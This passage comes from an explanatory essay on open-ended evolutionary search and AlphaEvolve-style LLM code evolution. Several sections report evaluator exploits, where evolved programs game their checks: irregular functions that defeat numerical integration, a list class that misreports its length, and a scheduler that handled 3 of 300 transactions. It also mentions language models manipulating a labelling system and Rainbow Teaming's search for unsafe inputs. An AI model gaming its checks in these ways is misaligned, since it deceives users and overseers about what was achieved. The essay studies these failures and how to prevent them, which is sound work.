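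| Program, in order of arrival | Cell | Time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | short code, little memory | 40 ms | kept, because the cell was empty |
| B | long code, little memory | 90 ms | kept, because the cell was empty |
| C, a variant of A | short code, little memory | 60 ms | discarded, because A is faster |
| D, a variant of B | long code, much memory | 25 ms | kept, because the cell was empty |

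A search that kept only the two fastest programs would have dropped B when C arrived, so it would never have bred D from B. So the grid is an archive of possible stepping stones as well as results. The Digital Red Queen uses MAP-Elites within each round, and some coding agents that rewrite themselves keep a looser archive for much the same reason.

The user has to choose the features, so the difficulty with the behaviour measure remains. The grid also grows quickly as features are added. With ten intervals per feature, two features give 100 cells and six give a million.

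Having programs compete only within their own cell gives partial protection against evaluator exploits. Suppose the tests check only that the output is in order, as in the GenProg experiment that produced the empty list. A program that always returns an empty list is very fast, so it will take the cell for short code and little memory. Real sorting programs can survive in the other cells, at least until mutation pads the exploit with useless code, which lets it take the long-code cell too.

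### POET: tasks that evolve with their solvers

MAP-Elites searches for many solutions to one task. Rui Wang, working with Lehman, Clune and Stanley, presented a system in 2019 that evolves the tasks as well. POET, short for Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer, keeps a population of pairs. Each pair consists of a terrain with obstacles such as gaps and stumps, and a neural network that is learning to walk a two-legged robot across it. The system repeats three steps:

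1. At intervals, it makes new terrains by slightly changing those that the robots already cross well. It rejects any that are too easy or too hard for the current networks, which is a minimal criterion for tasks, and admits the most novel of the rest. When the population is full, the oldest terrains drop out.
2. It trains each network on its own terrain.
3. It tries networks on each other's terrains, and replaces a network wherever a visiting one does better.

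The transfers in the third step let one terrain serve as a stepping stone for another. In one run, a robot on flat ground had settled into moving on one knee. A copy of its network went to a terrain with stumps, where it had to stand up to get over them. A descendant of that copy later returned to flat ground and replaced the kneeling walker. Further training on flat ground alone had not produced the same improvement.

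POET produced and solved terrains that networks could not learn to cross when trained on them from scratch. For the hardest terrains, training on a direct series of gradually more difficult versions also fell short. This supports the stepping-stone argument better than Picbreeder does, because the researchers tested these direct routes on terrains that POET had solved. But POET also generated its own target terrains, so it has not been shown to reach whatever terrain someone specifies in advance.

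### OMNI and OMNI-EPIC: asking a language model what is interesting

When the space of tasks is large enough, trivial novelty becomes a problem again. A system can favor tasks on which the agent is improving, a criterion known as learning progress, but the agent may keep improving on trivial variations, such as collecting five stones, then six, then seven. In 2023, Jenny Zhang, Lehman, Stanley and Clune proposed using a language model to identify which tasks are worth learning. In their method, OMNI, the model is told which tasks the agent already does well and predicts which others people would find interestingly different. Nobody has written a formula for what people find interesting, but language models have learned from a vast amount of text by people who care about some things more than others. In simulated worlds, agents trained with OMNI did better than agents trained on tasks chosen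 uniformly at random or by learning progress alone.

OMNI still chose from tasks that people had defined. In 2024 Maxence Faldor, Zhang, Antoine Cully and Clune extended it to OMNI-EPIC, in which a language model invents the tasks and writes each one as code, including the simulated world, the reward and the test of success. Another call to a language model compares each proposal with the most similar tasks in the archive and rejects it if it isn't interestingly new. An agent then trains on the accepted task, and the language model uses the agent's successes and failures to propose later tasks.

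In principle, this removes POET's limit on the kinds of task that can appear, since code can describe almost anything. But language models now write the task, write the test of success, and judge whether the task was worth setting. If the test has a gap, the agent can learn to exploit it, as our search for x² did.

### Evolving language models along with their tasks

*Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (Dai, Meinardus and colleagues, 2026) evolves language models. Its method, AC/DC, starts with at least three versions of the same model, each trained further for a different purpose. Crossover blends the weights of two parents, and mutation perturbs the result. A larger language model writes the tasks, each with a question, an answer and a scoring program. It makes a task harder or easier, or writes a new variant, depending on how many of the current models pass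 it.

Both populations have minimal criteria. A judge model removes language models that write gibberish, and the system drops tasks that no model can solve. The second rule removes impossible tasks, but it must also remove some that are too hard only for the current population. A language model also judges whether each new task differs enough from the three most similar earlier ones.

AC/DC describes each model by the list of tasks it passes and fails, rather than placing it in a fixed grid. It scores the model as novelty search does, by its average distance to its k nearest neighbours, but counts only better-performing models as neighbours. A mediocre model can therefore survive if the better ones succeed at different tasks.

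Dai and colleagues tested groups of evolved models on standard benchmarks they had not used during evolution. They measured *coverage*, the share of questions that at least one model in the group answers correctly. On average, groups of eight beat a single larger model from the same family by 10.2%, and GPT-4o by 3.0%.

However, a group's coverage rises with the number of models even if they are only guessing. Eight models guessing independently on questions with four options would cover 1 − (3/4)<sup>8</sup>, or about 90%, of them. A fairer comparison is with one ordinary model that answers each question eight times. The evolved groups beat this control by an average of 2.0%, though the group evolved from Qwen2 7B, one of the four base models, did slightly worse than the control. When the Qwen2 group had to give a single answer per question, it scored 2.2% below the larger model and 8.8%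 below GPT-4o. Evolution seems to have added some variety, but much of the gain in coverage comes from having eight attempts.

### When a learned judge is the criterion

When a language model judges interest or success, the criterion is not written out, so nobody can read it to look for gaps. Even a good judge may accept more bad candidates than good ones if good ones are rare. Suppose 40 of 1,000 proposed tasks are interesting, and the judge accepts 90% of these and 5% of the dull ones. It accepts 36 interesting tasks and 48 dull ones. If the search then breeds new tasks from all 84, variants that share whatever misled the judge are likely to be accepted too.

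In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) collect 26 accounts of unexpected results in machine learning and argue that models trained on internet-scale data can make such failures worse. They also cite a case in which language models manipulated a labelling system, which made their performance look better.

Samvelyan (2024), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, describes Rainbow Teaming, a method that uses evolutionary search to find weaknesses in language models. He and his colleagues filled a MAP-Elites grid with inputs that cause a model to give unsafe responses, so that each cell held the most effective input of its kind. The method helped to evaluate and improve the safety of Meta's Llama 3 models.

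The search needed a learned judge because no simple formula can determine whether a response is unsafe. The researchers compared two kinds of judge. In one version, a safety classifier gave each response a numerical score, and the input with the higher score occupied the cell. In the other, a language model judged which response was more unsafe, the one to the new input or the one to the cell's current input.

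The search that maximised the classifier's score did better on that score, but a separate model rated the results of the search guided by pairwise comparison more highly. The first search had apparently found evaluator exploits, in this case inputs whose responses the classifier overrated.

One reason comparison may hold up better is that a numerical score has a maximum. Once an input scores close to it, the classifier can hardly give a better one a higher score, so an overrated input may keep its cell indefinitely. A judge that compares two responses can always choose the newcomer. Its choice may depend on which response comes first, so the researchers had it judge the pairs in both orders to reduce this effect. The two judges were also different models, so the format of the question may not explain the whole difference. The separate model that exposed the problem could have made mistakes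 too, but neither search had been selecting inputs based on its ratings.

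## AlphaEvolve: a language model proposes and an evaluator selects

Rainbow Teaming used a trained model to judge its candidates, and one such judge apparently overrated some of them. Researchers searching for algorithms or mathematical objects can often avoid this problem by using a language model to write the candidates and ordinary code to score them.

### From random changes to a model's edits

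A random change seldom improves a program. Programmers do better because they know what the code is for, and public repositories record millions of their edits. In *Evolution through Large Models* (2022), Joel Lehman, Kenneth Stanley and colleagues at OpenAI mutated programs with a language model trained on such edits. The programs were short Python scripts that built walking robots out of masses and springs in a simulated two-dimensional world. MAP-Elites kept the best robot for each combination of height, width and mass, and the search produced hundreds of thousands of working robots from a few hand-written ones. The researchers also planted bugs in a small program. As they added more bugs, the chance of fixing all of them in one step fell much more steeply for random mutation than for the language model.

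In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind applied the idea to mathematics with a system called FunSearch. One of its targets was the *cap set* problem, which concerns the points in n dimensions whose coordinates are each 0, 1 or 2. Three points form a line if, in each coordinate, their values are all the same or all different. A cap set is a collection of these points that contains no line, and the problem is to find how large one can be. In eight dimensions, where there are 6,561 points, FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points, while the largest previously known had 496.

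In FunSearch, the language model rewrote only a function that assigns a priority to each point. A program written by FunSearch's designers goes through the points from highest priority to lowest and keeps each one that forms no line with two it has already kept. The score was the size of the resulting set. The record is easy to check, however the language model arrived at the function. Any two points determine the third point on their line, so it's enough to go through the 130,816 pairs in the set and confirm that the third point is never in it.

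Google DeepMind (2025) announced AlphaEvolve, a successor to FunSearch, in May 2025. FunSearch could evolve only one short Python function at a time and needed millions of samples from its language model. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) report in *AlphaEvolve* that the new system can evolve files of several hundred lines in any programming language and needs only thousands of samples. One evaluation can take hours on many machines, whereas FunSearch allowed at most 20 minutes on one processor.

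### One cycle of AlphaEvolve

The user supplies a program that runs, marks the parts that may change, and writes a function called `evaluate` that returns one or more scores. The starting program can be very crude. Novikov and colleagues illustrate a cycle with a program that trains a network to classify images:

1. *Sampling.* The system draws a parent from its database, along with some other good programs to serve as inspiration.
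2. *Prompt.* It puts these programs and their scores into a prompt, with any background the user has supplied, such as equations or research papers. In the example, an earlier program classifies 79.6% of images correctly and the parent 86.2%.
3. *Edit.* A language model replies with a *diff*, a list of changes. Each change quotes a passage exactly as it stands in the parent and gives the text that should replace it. Here the model suggests that the network is too small, extends it from three blocks to six, and switches to a different training method.
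4. *Evaluation.* The system applies the diff and runs the child on tests of increasing difficulty. A child that does badly at an early stage goes no further, which saves computing time.
5. *Storage.* The system adds promising children and their scores to the database.

The original version of AlphaEvolve used two language models, Gemini 2.0 Flash to produce many quick suggestions and the larger Gemini 2.0 Pro to produce fewer but better ones. A user can also have a language model grade qualities that are hard to express in code, such as simplicity, but the evaluation then relies partly on a learned judge again.

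The database combines islands with an archive in the style of MAP-Elites. Novikov and colleagues say little about how the archive defines its cells. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) gives program length and code complexity as examples of the measures that keep the programs diverse. With measures like these, a program and a padded copy of it could occupy different cells. Diversity also comes from scoring programs in several ways. Novikov and colleagues found that adding scores often improved results on the one they cared about, perhaps because programs that do well on different scores give the language model more varied examples. They also report that removing evolution, so that the model is always given the same starting program, made results worse on the two tasks they tested.

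For most mathematical problems, the evolved program is a search method rather than a solution. It receives the best object found so far and has a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve it. One slow call to the language model can therefore produce a program that makes millions of quick attempts. The results are also easier to trust, because the evaluator only has to check the object that the program returns, however strange the program is.

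### The 48 multiplications

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices (square tables of numbers) that takes 48 multiplications of numbers and works for complex numbers. The usual method for 2×2 matrices takes eight multiplications, and in 1969 Volker Strassen found one that takes seven. A 4×4 matrix is a 2×2 arrangement of 2×2 blocks, so applying Strassen's method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49.

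The evolved program had to find the weights for such a method. Each of the 48 products multiplies a weighted sum of entries from one matrix by a weighted sum of entries from the other, and each entry of the answer is a weighted sum of the products. The method is correct for all matrices if the weights satisfy 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 equations. The evaluator rounded the weights to whole or half numbers before checking the equations, so a method that was only approximately right could not pass. The score included both the number of multiplications and the share of random starting points from which the program reached that number, which gave the search a finer measure of progress.

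Novikov and colleagues describe this as the first improvement on Strassen's algorithm in this setting after 56 years. The last three words of "in this setting" matter, because methods with fewer than 49 multiplications already existed. Shmuel Winograd published one in 1968 that uses the identity

x<sub>1</sub>y<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub>y<sub>2</sub> = (x<sub>1</sub> + y<sub>2</sub>)(x<sub>2</sub> + y<sub>1</sub>) − x<sub>1</sub>x<sub>2</sub> − y<sub>1</sub>y<sub>2</sub>

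The subtracted products are the same for a whole row or column, so a program can compute them once and reuse them. For 4×4 matrices this also takes 48 multiplications, and Abraham Waksman got it down to 46 in 1970. But the identity requires y<sub>2</sub>x<sub>2</sub> to equal x<sub>2</sub>y<sub>2</sub>, which holds for numbers and generally fails for matrices. Nobody can therefore apply it to blocks, as one can with Strassen's method and AlphaEvolve's. Used repeatedly on matrices with 1,024 rows, the new method takes 48<sup>5</sup> multiplications instead of 49<sup>5</sup>, a saving of about 10%. (A method with 47 multiplications, found by an earlier DeepMind system in 2022, works only in arithmetic modulo 2.)

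In June 2025 Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic transformed AlphaEvolve's method into one with the same number of multiplications but only rational weights. This showed that the complex numbers were unnecessary, but it doesn't undermine AlphaEvolve's result, because they derived their method from it.

AlphaEvolve also improved the best known counts for 13 other matrix sizes. On more than 50 other mathematical problems, it matched the best known construction in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%. Some of these gains are tiny. For example, the bound in Paul Erdős's problem about overlapping sets fell from 0.380927 to 0.380924. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents a similar open-source system and reports that it matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks.

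### Google's own computers and its customers

Novikov and colleagues also report savings within Google, which outsiders can't check directly. One evolved program helps to assign jobs to machines in the company's data centres. Let c be the fraction of a machine's free processor capacity that a job would use, and m the fraction of its free memory. The program gives the machine a score of

−(c + m + m/c + c/m)

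and the scheduler prefers machines with higher scores. A machine where the job would use half of each resource scores −3, while one where it would use half the processor capacity and a tenth of the memory scores −5.8. The rule therefore tends to avoid filling a machine's processors while leaving memory that no other job can use. Google tested it on recent workloads that had played no part in the search, then introduced it everywhere. Novikov and colleagues say that it recovers 0.7% of the company's computing resources on average.

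Another evolved rule determines how to divide up large matrix multiplications when Google trains its Gemini models. The search used half of the matrix shapes engineers had collected, and the other half was held out for testing. The rule made this step 23% faster on average and shortened Gemini's training by 1%. In both cases the evolved code could affect efficiency but not correctness. The scheduler chooses only among machines that can run the job, and the division of a matrix doesn't change the product. This restriction and the held-out tests make the claims more credible. AlphaEvolve also removed unnecessary bits from a circuit in one of Google's chips, but this mattered less because other design tools later in the process independently found the same improvement.

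A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) listed further uses. According to the company, the system improved a program that corrects DNA sequencing errors, which reduced errors in detecting genetic variants by 30%, and it cut redundant writing to storage in Google's Spanner database by 20%. It also raised the share of power-grid problems for which a neural network found feasible solutions from 14% to over 88%. Google made AlphaEvolve generally available on its cloud service on 9 July 2026. *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) quotes customers such as FM Logistic, which reports a 10.4% improvement in warehouse routes. Google and its customers both have an interest in favourable figures.

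In one testimonial, a laboratory at Old Dominion University says that AlphaEvolve rediscovered a 1990s model of human mortality "with no prior knowledge of that literature". The laboratory may not have supplied the literature, but the language model had probably learned about it in training. In *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) report that AlphaEvolve guessed the answer to several classical problems within two attempts, which they attribute to the language model recognising the formulas.

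Buyers still have to provide the criterion. Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius list two requirements, a starting program and an evaluator, and Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve* advises that the starting code should already work correctly. For example, the retailer Coolblue wanted better demand forecasts, and its evaluator combined accuracy over the first seven days with accuracy over 28 days. The evaluator also heavily penalized forecasting too little, which required someone at Coolblue to decide that running out of stock was worse than having too much.

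### Sixty-seven mathematical problems

The study by Georgiev and colleagues is the broadest public test of AlphaEvolve. Two of the four researchers worked at Google DeepMind, and the other two were the university mathematicians Javier Gómez-Serrano and Terence Tao. They tested the system on 67 problems from the literature and reported failures as well as successes. AlphaEvolve matched the best known result in most cases and improved on it in several. Setting up a problem usually took a few hours at most.

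The *kissing number* is the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 spheres, beating the previous record of 592. The true maximum could be as high as 868, the best proven upper limit. AlphaEvolve could not help to lower that limit, because finding one arrangement doesn't rule out a larger one.

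Human knowledge often improved AlphaEvolve's results. The system could not improve a bound on sets of whole numbers whose differences cover every number up to n until the mathematicians showed it code for a known construction. It then lowered the bound from 2.6571 to 2.6390. On another problem, it got better results once they told it that a better construction existed, without describing it. Georgiev and colleagues found that experts in a problem always did much better with the system than non-experts. They concluded that, with the language models of 2025, it excelled at finding results that were already within reach of current mathematics but that nobody had had time to find, and that it was probably not the right tool for problems that need a deep new idea.

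### An evaluator for packing circles

How much to trust such results depends on the evaluator. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (Bérczi, 2026) explains AlphaEvolve with the problem of fitting N equal circles, as large as possible, into a unit square without overlaps. The evolved program returns only the circles' centres, and the evaluator computes the largest radius they allow.

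```
evaluate(centres):
    reject unless there are exactly N points inside the square
    wall = shortest distance from any centre to a side
    pair = shortest distance between any two centres
    return the smaller of wall and pair / 2
```

Circles of radius r stay inside the square if every centre is at least r from the sides, and they don't overlap if every two centres are at least 2r apart. The evaluator computes a radius that meets both conditions, so the circles fit whatever centres the program returns. The program can't report too large a radius because it returns only the centres. Without the first line, which checks the number of centres, a program asked for two circles could return the single point (0.5, 0.5) and score 0.5.

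Now suppose a less careful designer lets the program return a radius as well. The evaluator uses an exact check that the circles stay inside the square, but it tests for overlaps only at 100 sample points, on a grid with coordinates 0.05, 0.15, ..., 0.95 in each direction. It rejects a packing if any sample point lies inside both circles, and otherwise returns the stated radius. The largest radius two circles can have without overlapping is about 0.2929.

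| Centres | Stated radius | Score from 100 sample points | Score from the distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.25, 0.25) and (0.75, 0.75) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| (0.2928, 0.2928) and (0.7072, 0.7072) | 0.2928 | 0.2928 | 0.2928 |
| (0.296, 0.296) and (0.704, 0.704) | 0.296 | 0.296 | 0.2885 |
| (0.3, 0.3) and (0.7, 0.7) | 0.3 | rejected | 0.2828 |

The packing with a radius of 0.296 is impossible. Its circles overlap in a sliver about 0.13 long and 0.015 wide, which fits between the sample points. The sampling evaluator ranks it above every genuine packing, so selection will favour it.

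A finer grid reduces the error but doesn't eliminate it. In this arrangement, 100 sample points allow a radius up to 0.0035 too large, and 10,000 points allow one up to 0.000035 too large. Even the smaller error is more than ten times AlphaEvolve's improvement on Erdős's problem. When real improvements are this small, a search could easily exploit the grid's error before it finds one. The reliable fix is to replace the samples with a condition that covers every point at once, such as a check on the distance between the centres.

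### The "cheating phenomenon"

Georgiev and colleagues use this name for cases in which AlphaEvolve exploited a flaw in the set-up instead of solving the problem. One flaw they list is having the evaluator approximate a condition that should hold everywhere, such as a function being positive, by checking it only at separate points. Another is relying on answers from cheap, unreliable language models.

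The phenomenon appeared in the first problem they tried, which was to find a function that makes a certain ratio of integrals as large as possible. AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and the evaluator estimated the integrals numerically. Eventually AlphaEvolve always found a highly irregular function that exploited the numerical method and got an impossibly high score. Numerical methods evaluate a function only at certain points, so a function that is tiny at those points and large between them can appear to have almost no area under it. If that area is in the denominator, the estimated ratio becomes enormous.

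The mathematicians say that they would now allow only step functions, which stay constant over intervals of a fixed width. The area under a step function is a finite sum of widths times heights, which the evaluator can calculate without sampling. The other integral in the ratio compares the function with a shifted copy of itself, and it changes linearly as the copy moves from one step to the next. Its smallest value therefore occurs at one of a finite number of shifts, and the evaluator can check them all. Unlike a finer grid, this restriction removes the gap, but it also excludes some functions. AlphaEvolve had improved several related bounds with step functions.

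Rounding can cause a similar error. In another problem, the score depended on the last point at which a function changes sign. The function contained a polynomial, whose large positive and negative terms can nearly cancel. Ordinary computer arithmetic keeps only about 16 digits, so a rounding error can then hide a sign change and make the score too good. Georgiev and colleagues tried two verifiers, a fast one that used ordinary arithmetic and was "leaky", and a slower, more reliable one that used exact fractions. For a related sphere-packing problem, they needed extra digits and exact fractions to define the verifier at all.

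For the kissing number, the evaluator added up the overlaps between spheres. A total of zero would mean the arrangement was correct, but rounding often makes exactly zero unattainable. The researchers therefore accepted a candidate with a total below about 10<sup>−20</sup>, then proved the record with a mathematical argument that an exact arrangement must exist nearby.

Proof also helped when the researchers wanted a construction that works for infinitely many cases. One problem concerned sets that contain a line in every direction, in a three-dimensional geometry with p<sup>3</sup> points, where p is a prime number. They scored each program by its average result over many large primes. A program can do well on all of these primes and still fail on another, so the researchers gave AlphaEvolve's construction to another AI system, Deep Think, which derived a formula for the construction's size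 and a proof. A third system, AlphaProof, turned Deep Think's proof into one that a computer could check line by line. The proof for four dimensions was too difficult for AlphaProof, so the mathematicians checked it by hand.

The impossible scores in the researchers' first problem at least made the flaw obvious. A false result that beats the record by a plausible amount is more dangerous because it looks like what they hoped to find.

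### Finding the criterion by trial

Even mathematicians may not be able to state their aim precisely before they start. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026) observed 11 mathematicians using AlphaEvolve on problems of their own choice. In three months they ran more than 2,300 experiments, an average of over 200 each. A typical user started with short runs, looked at the results, changed the set-up and started again, and left a run going for days only after several such rounds. Bäuerle and colleagues call this process *intentmaking*, because users discovered what they wanted while trying to specify it.

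One participant wanted to cut all the edges of a shape with as few planes as possible. The obvious score, the number of planes, didn't show whether the search was getting closer, like the flat ground that Minsky described. The participant asked for partial scores, so that a solution with six planes would score 5.1 if it was close to needing only five. A member of the AlphaEvolve team suggested favouring solutions in which five planes cut almost all the edges over those in which six planes cut equal shares. The participant thought it natural to reward cutting most of the edges, but warned that cutting 99% of them is a very different problem from cutting all of them. The team member then suggested a high penalty for each missing edge, which would let the search pass through incomplete solutions while still favouring complete ones. The penalty makes the search easier, but replaces an exact criterion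 with a proxy that somebody has to tune.

Evaluator exploits were common. In one case, a program created its own version of Python's list "in which it updated the meaning of length". Python finds a list's length by running code that belongs to the list, so a program that defines its own kind of list can make it return any length. In the packing problem above, such a list could contain one centre but return a length of two, which would defeat the check on the number of centres. AlphaEvolve cannot edit the evaluator, but here part of the candidate's code runs inside it. A designer can prevent this particular trick by copying the output into an ordinary list before counting.

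To catch such problems early, the developers added a language model that compares each set-up with a list of known exploits. Users found it helpful, but new exploits still appeared during the runs. One user said that often when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating". Users learned to look at pictures of the solutions and at the objects themselves, because the programs could be over 1,000 lines long.

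We can't tell from the study how often exploits occur, because it relies mainly on interviews and messages and gives no count. The researchers also worked for the company that makes AlphaEvolve, although this gives them little reason to exaggerate the cheating. The participants did not have to pay for computing, and people on a budget might test fewer versions of a criterion or think harder about the first one.

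Bérczi describes the same process as a user. For each of three problems he ran about ten experiments, lasting from a few hours to two days, and found that several short runs were essential for closing loopholes. One loophole involved the numbering of a graph's points. A graph is a set of points with lines between some of them, and renumbering the points does not change it. An evaluator that always uses the same numbering can reward a program that has merely adapted to it. Bérczi's evaluators therefore scrambled each test case at random several times and generally counted only the worst result, so that one lucky numbering could not earn a program a good score. He also made some conditions absolute and gave partial credit only to programs that met them.

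### Which problems have a trustworthy evaluator

The safest problems ask for a finite object whose every requirement a computer can check exactly, such as a cap set or a method for multiplying matrices. Checking the object is easy even when finding it is extremely hard, and a second person can write an independent checker in an afternoon. Problems about continuous functions or shapes can be almost as safe if someone finds a finite condition that guarantees the rest, as with the circles and the step functions. In engineering, Google's scheduling rule was fairly safe because a bad rule could waste capacity but could not assign a job to a machine unable to run it. A demand forecast is less safe because even a held-out test covers only the past. Novikov and colleagues exclude problems that require manual experiments because AlphaEvolve needs an automatic score.

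Even an exact evaluator may measure only part of what its user wants. Mathematicians generally want to understand why something is true, and Bäuerle and colleagues point out that a table of unexplained coordinates can answer a question without adding to anyone's understanding. AlphaEvolve's results have sometimes led to understanding. Its constructions inspired two papers by Tao, one of which improves on the construction it had found. But that understanding came from Tao, as the evaluator had measured only the size of the sets.

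A trustworthy evaluator also doesn't make the search open-ended. The kissing number in 11 dimensions is at most 868, so nobody can improve on 593 more than 275 times. In self-play, an opponent can keep posing new problems. AlphaEvolve's search mode is similar in that each new program has to beat the best result so far, but that record can only get closer to a fixed limit. Bäuerle and colleagues report that in most charts the score rises quickly and then flattens.

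Novelty comes from choosing another problem or changing the criterion, and in these studies people mostly made those choices. Language models are already taking over some of this work. A Gemini-based literature search suggested one of the 67 problems, and an AI assistant drafted many of the evaluators in the user study. A system that did all of this itself could continue after exhausting any one problem, but it would also have to notice when a list reported a false length.

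## How much the evolutionary loop adds to the language model

AlphaEvolve's developers reported that switching evolution off worsened results on two tasks. But language models are trained on so much code that they might write many of the same programs if asked often enough. In earlier comparisons of evolutionary methods with simpler ones, random search beat Friedberg's machine, and a short list of deletions did as well as GenProg. Several studies published in 2026 compared language models with and without evolution, giving them similar resources in both cases.

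### Sampling instead of evolving

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) tests two simple methods. *Independent sampling* sends a language model the same prompt many times and keeps the program with the best score. *Sampling with examples* generates programs in batches. From the second batch on, each prompt also includes three programs, with their scores, picked at random from those in the previous batch that ran without crashing. New programs can therefore reuse ideas from earlier ones, but a program's score doesn't affect its chance of being picked. The model can still favour the best of its three examples because it sees their scores.

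They compared both methods with ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, and with AIDE, which was built for machine learning competitions. Each method had $20 of model calls per mathematical problem, 50 programs per programming contest, or 24 hours per machine learning competition.

| Tasks | Evolutionary system | Independent sampling did at least as well | Sampling with examples did at least as well |
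|---|---|---|---|
| 9 mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve paper | ShinkaEvolve | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| 10 programming contests | ShinkaEvolve | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| 10 machine learning competitions | AIDE | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

On the mathematical problems, sampling with examples beat independent sampling four times, lost twice and tied three times. Inheritance therefore seems to help somewhat, while the selection that ShinkaEvolve adds made no visible difference. The evidence is thin, because Gideoni and colleagues had the budget for only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, and a single lucky run could change the count. Matching ShinkaEvolve also doesn't always mean doing well. For the kissing number in 11 dimensions, both sampling methods found 438 spheres and ShinkaEvolve found 402, all far below the 593 found by AlphaEvolve, probably with a much larger budget.

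*CodeEvolve* is more favourable to evolution. Under equal evaluation budgets, its system beat ShinkaEvolve and another open-source system, OpenEvolve, on six of nine problems, which the paper attributes to the interaction between the system's components. This suggests that the design of an evolutionary system matters, but all three systems are evolutionary, so the comparison doesn't show how well repeated sampling would have done.

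### What an attempt costs

Studies often give each method the same number of programs to try. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) argues that this favours evolution, because each evolutionary attempt uses more tokens, the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes and that providers charge for. The prompt for an independent sample contains only the task description, whereas an evolutionary prompt also contains the program to be edited and part of the archive. With GPT-5 mini as the language model, an independent sample used 4,100 to 6,000 tokens and an evolutionary attempt used 16,000 to 39,000.

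Oved and colleagues compared the logs of 600 evolutionary runs, 40 for each combination of three methods and five tasks, with 8,000 independent attempts per task. The table gives the best score from evolution divided by the best score from independent attempts, so 1.05 means evolution scored 5% higher.

| Task | Equal number of programs | Equal number of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn problem (placing points so that the smallest triangle they form is as large as possible) | 1.31 to 1.33 | 1.23 to 1.28 |
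| Planning data transfers between clouds | 1.02 to 1.06 | 0.99 to 1.05 |
| Packing circles | 1.02 to 1.04 | 1.01 to 1.04 |
| Scheduling database transactions | 1.03 to 1.04 | 1.02 to 1.04 |
| Serving language models | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Counting tokens lowers evolution's average advantage over sampling only from 9% to 7%, so on most tasks the advantage was small by either count. These figures support a weaker claim than the one made by Oved and colleagues, who call the margin "often an accounting artifact". The extra attempts that token counting allowed did little for sampling because it had almost stopped improving. The last doubling of the number of samples raised the best score by 0.00% for circles and 1.37% for the Heilbronn problem. Evolution was still improving when the comparison ended, so a longer comparison might have widened its lead.

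Rerunning the winning programs led to a far bigger correction. On transaction scheduling, one evolutionary method had seemed to beat sampling by a factor of 5.06, but its best program had scheduled only 3 of the 300 transactions, and the scorer had accepted this. Excluding such programs reduced the factor to 1.02. Only 3 of the 120 runs on this task ended with a program that used this exploit ranked first, but in the worst of them the 69 best programs all used it, because selection kept choosing such programs as parents for new ones.

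A small margin can matter. AlphaEvolve improved the record for packing 26 circles into a square by less than 0.1%, so a 4% advantage would be very large on a problem like that. The margin also depends on the model. On the data transfer task, evolution and sampling were nearly level with GPT-5 mini, but evolution beat sampling by 53% to 59% with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

### A task where sampling failed

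The strongest evidence for the evolutionary loop comes from Jaswal, Baghel and Chopra (2026), in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models*. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns a task by trial and error from rewards. Their system, LIMEN, evolves two pieces of code, one that determines what the agent observes and one that determines when it gets a reward. To score a pair, LIMEN trains three agents with it and measures how often they complete the task.

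In one task, the agent had to put an object next to another on a 9×9 grid. Jaswal and colleagues sampled 30 pairs independently, and agents trained with them succeeded 2.1% of the time on average. LIMEN also tried 30 pairs, and agents trained with its best one succeeded 97% of the time. Comparing an average with a maximum exaggerates the gap, but even the best independent sample did much worse than LIMEN's best pair. With four further runs of LIMEN on this task, the five results ranged from 87% to 100%. On a harder task with several rooms, LIMEN's reported success rate of 76% came from the best of five runs, and three of the others stayed below 10%.

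Several features of the task could explain why sampling did so much worse here than in the other studies. One is the small number of attempts. If one sample in 100 is good, 30 samples have a 26% chance of including a good one. Gideoni and colleagues drew 2,000 samples for each mathematical problem, which at the same rate would almost certainly include several good ones. Evolutionary prompts probably used more tokens here too, so with the same number of tokens, sampling should have had more than 30 attempts. But every extra attempt would also have required training more agents.

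A sampled program for a mathematical problem can also contain its own search, which may try a vast number of arrangements within its time limit. The program can then do well even if the language model only roughly identified where to look. LIMEN's agents also search, by learning, but this can't make up for a poor choice of what they observe.

The most important feature may be how much the model learns from the results of running a program. It is hard to predict whether an agent will learn from a particular reward. For a four-legged robot that had to recover from being pushed, an early program rewarded the robot's position only while it stood upright. A later one removed that condition and made other changes, and success rose from 32% to 55%. LIMEN's prompts included success rates, error messages and advice that depended on how well the parent program had done, while the prompts for the independent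 samples included none of this. In the machine learning competitions, nearly every first attempt crashed over some undocumented detail of the data, so Gideoni and colleagues had to let even their simple methods debug programs until the programs ran.

The LIMEN experiment shows that feedback helped, but it doesn't separate the effect of feedback from that of selection. Sampling with examples, which provides feedback without favouring the best parents, might have done as well. On a Heilbronn problem that Gideoni and colleagues tested, sampling with examples scored 0.0365, compared with 0.0356 for ShinkaEvolve and 0.0334 for independent sampling (higher is better). If this holds more widely, search on such tasks needs to build on earlier programs but doesn't necessarily need to choose them carefully.

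### Selecting on noisy scores

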